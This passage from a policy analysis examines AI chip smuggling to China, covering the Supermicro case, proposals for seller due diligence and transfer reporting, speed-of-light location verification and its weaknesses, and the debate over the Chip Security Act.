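The Supermicro case only partly fits Grunewald's picture of sellers who would rather not know. The company's compliance team did check for smuggling, and if the charges are true, the people who deceived the team included a senior vice-president whose job was to bring in business. A law that depends on what "the company" knew works badly when some of its staff want to find smuggling and an executive profits from it.

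Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it had a "robust compliance program". Five days later, Supermicro (2026) published a letter from its chief executive that called the company "a victim of the elaborate schemes".

The company's history makes this less convincing. Gerut (2026) recounts in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* that Liaw left Supermicro during an internal accounting investigation in the late 2010s. He came back as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, about two months after the alleged scheme began. A 2024 inquiry, which followed the resignation of the company's auditor, examined export controls and the rehiring of people who had left over the accounting affair. After the arrests, Supermicro's board ran a new investigation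 and found no evidence that current senior managers, who no longer included Liaw, knew of the scheme.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

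Supermicro is not a defendant, but a grand jury has subpoenaed it about both the indictment and its compliance programme, and BIS and the SEC have also demanded information. BIS's next steps will show how seriously it takes civil liability. At the maximum rate, a fine on the $510 million alone could in theory exceed $1 billion.

Other cases have followed. Six men were charged within three weeks in the spring of 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the October indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a small technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say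 he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. The cases in Taiwan and California are still accusations.

### Asking sellers to check more

Grunewald and Fist want the chip companies to do much more due diligence. Some already go beyond the legal minimum. An industry association lists measures such as verifying customers' addresses, forbidding resale by contract, auditing distributors' sales and giving employees an anonymous way to report smuggling, though it doesn't say which companies take which measures. Grunewald and Fist think these steps help but won't cut smuggling dramatically, because most of it happens after the distributor has sold the chips.

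They propose working through Nvidia, which would tighten its own checks on every substantial purchase, require the same of the companies that build and distribute its servers, and refuse to supply those that didn't comply. Nvidia and other exporters would give BIS and congressional committees confidential compliance plans, and BIS would periodically check that the companies were following them, if necessary by inspecting their records on past customers.

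Nvidia could afford this, having earned $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Grunewald and Fist argue that American demand was strong enough for Nvidia to drop suspect buyers in Asia and sell the chips in the US instead. Server builders also can't easily switch to another chip supplier, because of Nvidia's market share.

If sellers have little incentive to look, as Grunewald argues, a voluntary scheme won't change much unless those who refuse to look harder face consequences. BIS's periodic checks are meant to put pressure on sellers. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could do these checks without more money, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of an agency that can't keep up with its existing work. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further and calls for consistently enforced verification requirements for intermediaries. Licensing also provides some pressure, since BIS can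 make better checks a condition of approval.

The companies have mostly responded to reports of smuggling by restating their obligations. Nvidia says it insists that its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and Supermicro says it follows all American requirements on the sale and export of its systems. Neither reply covers what happens two or three sales later, which is what the proposal is meant to address.

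### Fake cloud companies and real ones

People use "cloud loophole" for two different practices. One is the cloud-company route in Grunewald and Fist's model, which is a better-disguised form of ordinary smuggling. In the other, a genuine provider outside China keeps its chips and rents them to Chinese customers over the internet. This second practice has mostly been legal.

Grunewald and Fist's estimate of up to ten fake cloud providers is rough. They estimated that Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam each had about ten cloud companies of a suitable size, and assumed that at most a quarter of these were fake. Low electricity use, few maintenance requests or a lack of customers can expose a fake provider, so a careful one would keep some of its chips and run a real business with them.

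This makes the two practices hard to tell apart from outside, as the dispute over Megaspeed shows. The company, which denies wrongdoing, reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found that it has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China. Chinese ownership would matter a great deal under the export rules, but it wouldn't prove that any chips had left the data centre.

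The law has restricted renting chips much less than buying them. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside the EAR, which cover goods, software and technology. The October 2023 limits on sales to Chinese companies also apply to their subsidiaries abroad, and the Commerce Department issued guidance on these limits on 31 May 2026. But such a subsidiary could still rent the chips from someone else.

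The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by controlling sales of chips to data centres with large Chinese customers. But it depends on what the seller knows, so it has the same problem that Grunewald describes with shell companies. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and let BIS control remote access itself. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

Grunewald has written little about renting chips, mainly arguing that Washington could revoke remote access but has no way to recall a chip already in China. Renting is therefore the lesser problem as long as the government knows who is using the chips. It isn't necessarily a small one, because the estimates of China's share of the world's computing power leave out rented chips.

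## Tracking chips after sale: notification, location verification and the Chip Security Act

After an AI chip has changed hands once or twice, neither BIS nor Nvidia can be sure where it is. Grunewald and Fist propose requiring owners to tell BIS when they sell or move large numbers of chips, and having the chips respond to electronic queries that show roughly where they are. Congress has taken up the second idea in the Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in December 2026, though in a looser form than Grunewald and Fist proposed.

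### A duty to report transfers

Grunewald and Fist drafted a notification rule that BIS could add to the EAR, modelled on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras. It would apply when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location within three months and a foreign company or place is involved. Moving servers between two buildings of the same company would count, but lending or leasing them wouldn't.

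The previous owner has to report the transfer, with a purchase order if there is one and a spreadsheet listing each item's serial number, new owner and new address. According to the paper's summary of the rule, reports are due within a month. Under the draft text, however, owners have until the end of the following month, so BIS might not hear about a sale on 1 March until 30 April.

The threshold is also higher than it looks, because the draft counts items in the export category for computers and similar products. If a server with eight chips is one item, a company could move 800 chips in three months without telling anyone. Loose chips have their own category, which the draft doesn't mention.

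The rule would have covered the order for 300 servers that went through a Malaysian shell company in 2024. The seller would have had to tell BIS that a new company had bought them, and BIS could have asked what the company wanted them for. If one of the servers had later turned up in China, BIS could have used its serial number to identify the last reported owner. Single servers, like most of the shipments C4ADS found, would stay below the threshold, as would a big order that smugglers split among several shell companies.

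A smuggler might also not report. Grunewald and Fist answer that small foreign distributors would comply because BIS could fine them, put them on its trade blacklist and advise Nvidia to cut them off. Those penalties should deter a distributor that plans to stay in business, but they won't deter a shell company that is set up for one order and costs a few thousand dollars to replace. The useful reports would therefore come from the honest seller who supplies the smuggler.

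Grunewald and Fist think BIS could run the system on its current budget. Collecting the data would be cheap, since companies would email their spreadsheets to BIS. But someone would have to read them, and Grunewald had complained a year earlier that BIS agents were already working from giant spreadsheets.

### How a chip shows where it is

A notification contains only what the owner chooses to write. Location verification gets evidence from the chip. Two of Grunewald's colleagues, Brass and Aarne, set out the method in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They rejected GPS because its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and because anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Their method relies instead on the speed of light:

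1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a query over the internet.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so the server knows which chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. The signal had to cover the distance twice, so half the time, multiplied by the speed of light in fibre, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
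4. The server repeats the query and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion and detours only ever add delay.

Light in fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, the sum is:

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Sumatra, and the test can't show which. As Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

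A smuggler can't beat this test by slowing the reply, because that makes the chip look farther away. Speeding up the reply is hard. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight private cable. A radio or laser link through the air is 50% faster, but would still take about 17 milliseconds. IAPS suggests calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum if such links ever become a problem. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out China.

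### What the test can't show

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. IAPS used measured delays between cities to work out what a hypothetical landmark server in Osaka could show. The reply time from a chip in Tokyo would show that it was within 933 km. The reply from a chip in Shanghai would be so slow that the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km, although Shanghai is less than a third of that distance away. Internet routing can make the mismatch between distance and delay much larger. Messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far.

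An honest owner with a poor connection would therefore fail the test unless there was a landmark nearby. The problem is worst close to China, where the circle has to be small. A reply has to come back within one millisecond to show that a chip is within 100 km of a landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline that builds on the IAPS work of the same name, recommends extra landmarks near such borders. It also recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, since some internet providers route domestic traffic through other countries.

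A missing response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in Shenzhen, it may have broken, or its owner may have changed a firewall setting. BIS learns only that someone should check. Suppose foreign owners held a million tracked chips and 1 percent stopped responding for innocent reasons. BIS would have 10,000 chips to ask about, more than five times the number of end-use checks it made in fiscal 2025. Many of those chips would belong to the same few owners, so there would be fewer enquiries than chips, but the method still requires inspectors.

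The signature also proves only that the key is nearby. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave the key on a computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. They propose identifying chips by small hardware quirks instead, which worked up to 100 percent of the time in small tests. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would presumably be much harder than printing false labels, but a state might think it worth the effort.

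The method also doesn't address remote access. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip will still pass the location check because it is in Malaysia.

Even so, location verification would have seriously hindered the schemes that investigators have uncovered. The replica servers that allegedly deceived Supermicro's auditors could not have signed a reply to a location test. Grunewald and Fist suggest a first test within a month of shipping and regular tests after that. The regular tests matter more because the broker in the 2024 case kept the servers in Malaysia for some weeks before sending them on, so they would have passed the first test.

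### The cost, and what Nvidia has already built

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes roughly that sum to the firmware update alone, but IAPS's estimate also covers the landmark servers, and IAPS thought several dozen of them would be enough. The arithmetic is plausible, since 36 servers at the top of IAPS's price range would cost $810,000 over three years.

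Transformer also gives a later and much higher IAPS estimate for the landmarks, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year
500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

The higher figure is about the price of 400 H100s, a tiny fraction of the value of the trade. It might be lower if the operator rented existing cloud servers, as the developers of a successful demonstration on H100s did. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of investigating chips that don't respond.

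*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough independent assessment. It concludes that location verification could be done at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the method's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. CSET recommends combining the queries with physical inspections. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip is resold, and having an independent body run the servers.

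In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Its use was optional at first. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

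This change matters because a cloud company is an ideal front for smuggling chips in bulk. It won't help much with resellers and shell companies, which aren't neoclouds and often don't buy from Nvidia.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The first House version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export, but did not specify a technique. Export licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Commerce would also have to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

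The sponsors soon softened the bill. A July redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed several acceptable methods, including queries from a landmark server, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and certificates from American-headquartered companies that they still controlled their chips. It also stated that nothing in the bill should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch. The August version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), no longer included the study of ways to alter smuggled chips.

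The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, though some coverage misreported the committee vote as passage by Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which keeps the one-year deadline and calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Audits still count as verification, but Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that this is a serious weakness.

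By December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text was not public the next day, so the bill's deadline and list of methods could still change.

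The bill differs from Grunewald and Fist's proposals on both verification and reporting. They wanted chips to verify their own location, and they called manual and one-off checks "insufficient" because smugglers fool inspectors easily. The bill would let Commerce accept audits instead. Grunewald and Fist's notification rule would cover every large transfer, while the bill would require licence holders to report only when they have credible information that something is wrong. The 2025 drafts would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it.

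Grunewald and Fist also thought BIS could start without Congress, by making location checks a condition of export licences. That option was of little use when few buyers outside China needed a licence, but it has become more useful now that many sales to Southeast Asia require one.

Their paper describes the original bill in one sentence and does not endorse it. In Transformer's article on the bill, Grunewald explains how smuggling and location checks work but does not give an opinion on the legislation.

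In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, writes that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has confirmed this work is under way.

### Kill switches and security holes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could make American chips and the systems that depend on them easier to attack. Nvidia has campaigned on similar lines, insisting that its chips do not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors.

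The 2025 drafts of the Chip Security Act, including the passage the Center for AI Safety quotes, do not require a kill switch, but they do not stop a company from adding one either. The centre's *The Chip Security Act* therefore overstates this when it replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

Foreign buyers' suspicion also has some basis, though the fear that location checks will lead to a kill switch is better founded than the belief that they already are one. IAPS suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, and the first version of the bill ordered a study of a similar idea. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*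 (2026).

The checks also carry a smaller risk. Any software that answers outside queries gives attackers another target, and a data centre kept offline for security would have to open a connection. But the chip only has to sign a short message, and the server receives no information about the data the chip is processing. The best argument for keeping audits in the bill is that owners who can't accept even this limited exposure could use them instead.

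### Foreign trust and sales

Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers doubt the privacy and reliability of American technology, and that some might turn to Huawei. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer links their concern to the bill.

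Supporters reply that tracking would make it safer to sell more chips abroad. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* calls the bill "essential" to spreading American AI technology, and the bill's preamble says security mechanisms could allow looser export rules. This argument was speculative in 2025 but is stronger now that Malaysia and its neighbours face licensing, because buyers there face American oversight either way and may mind an automatic check less than waiting for a licence. But supporters can't promise looser rules in return for tracking, since the 2025 drafts only ask Commerce to recommend where tracking might justify more flexibility.

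The drafts also contain a safeguard for sales. Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year and could try to extend American controls to their chips. If that failed and foreign chips were plentiful enough to defeat the law's purpose, Commerce could waive the requirements.

### Is it feasible in time?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other critics have pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

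The point about design time applies only if the checks need new hardware, and the supporters think they don't. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be "that much work" (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). One IAPS estimate is that the whole job could take as little as six months. Foster says that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

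Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. The Newsroom America article that relays the account also refers to Jensen Huang's resignation, although Huang testified as chief executive three weeks later. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because Nvidia can't easily maintain that location software is infeasible if it can require its foreign cloud customers to use it.

It is less clear whether the checks would work against an owner who wants to cheat. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies already use such queries to confirm which country their data is in, and that the hard part is knowing whether the replies are genuine. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware for chips, says in the article that authenticated connections can solve this. But those companies are mostly checking on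 suppliers who want to keep them as customers, and a smuggler with physical access to the chip has more time and more to gain from cheating.

### Does Washington want to know?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and that this might not be true for much longer. A few months later, the government approved H200 sales to China, which seemed to support his view.

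Congress has since moved the other way by including the AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell chips to China in the same defence package. The ban gives smugglers a reason to continue, so the government has a reason to look for them. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Chip Security Act would not guarantee this if Commerce settles for audits.

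Looser rules can also require tracking. For example, ByteDance and Tencent must keep most of their licensed H200s outside mainland China. A server in Singapore could check this daily for every chip that responds.
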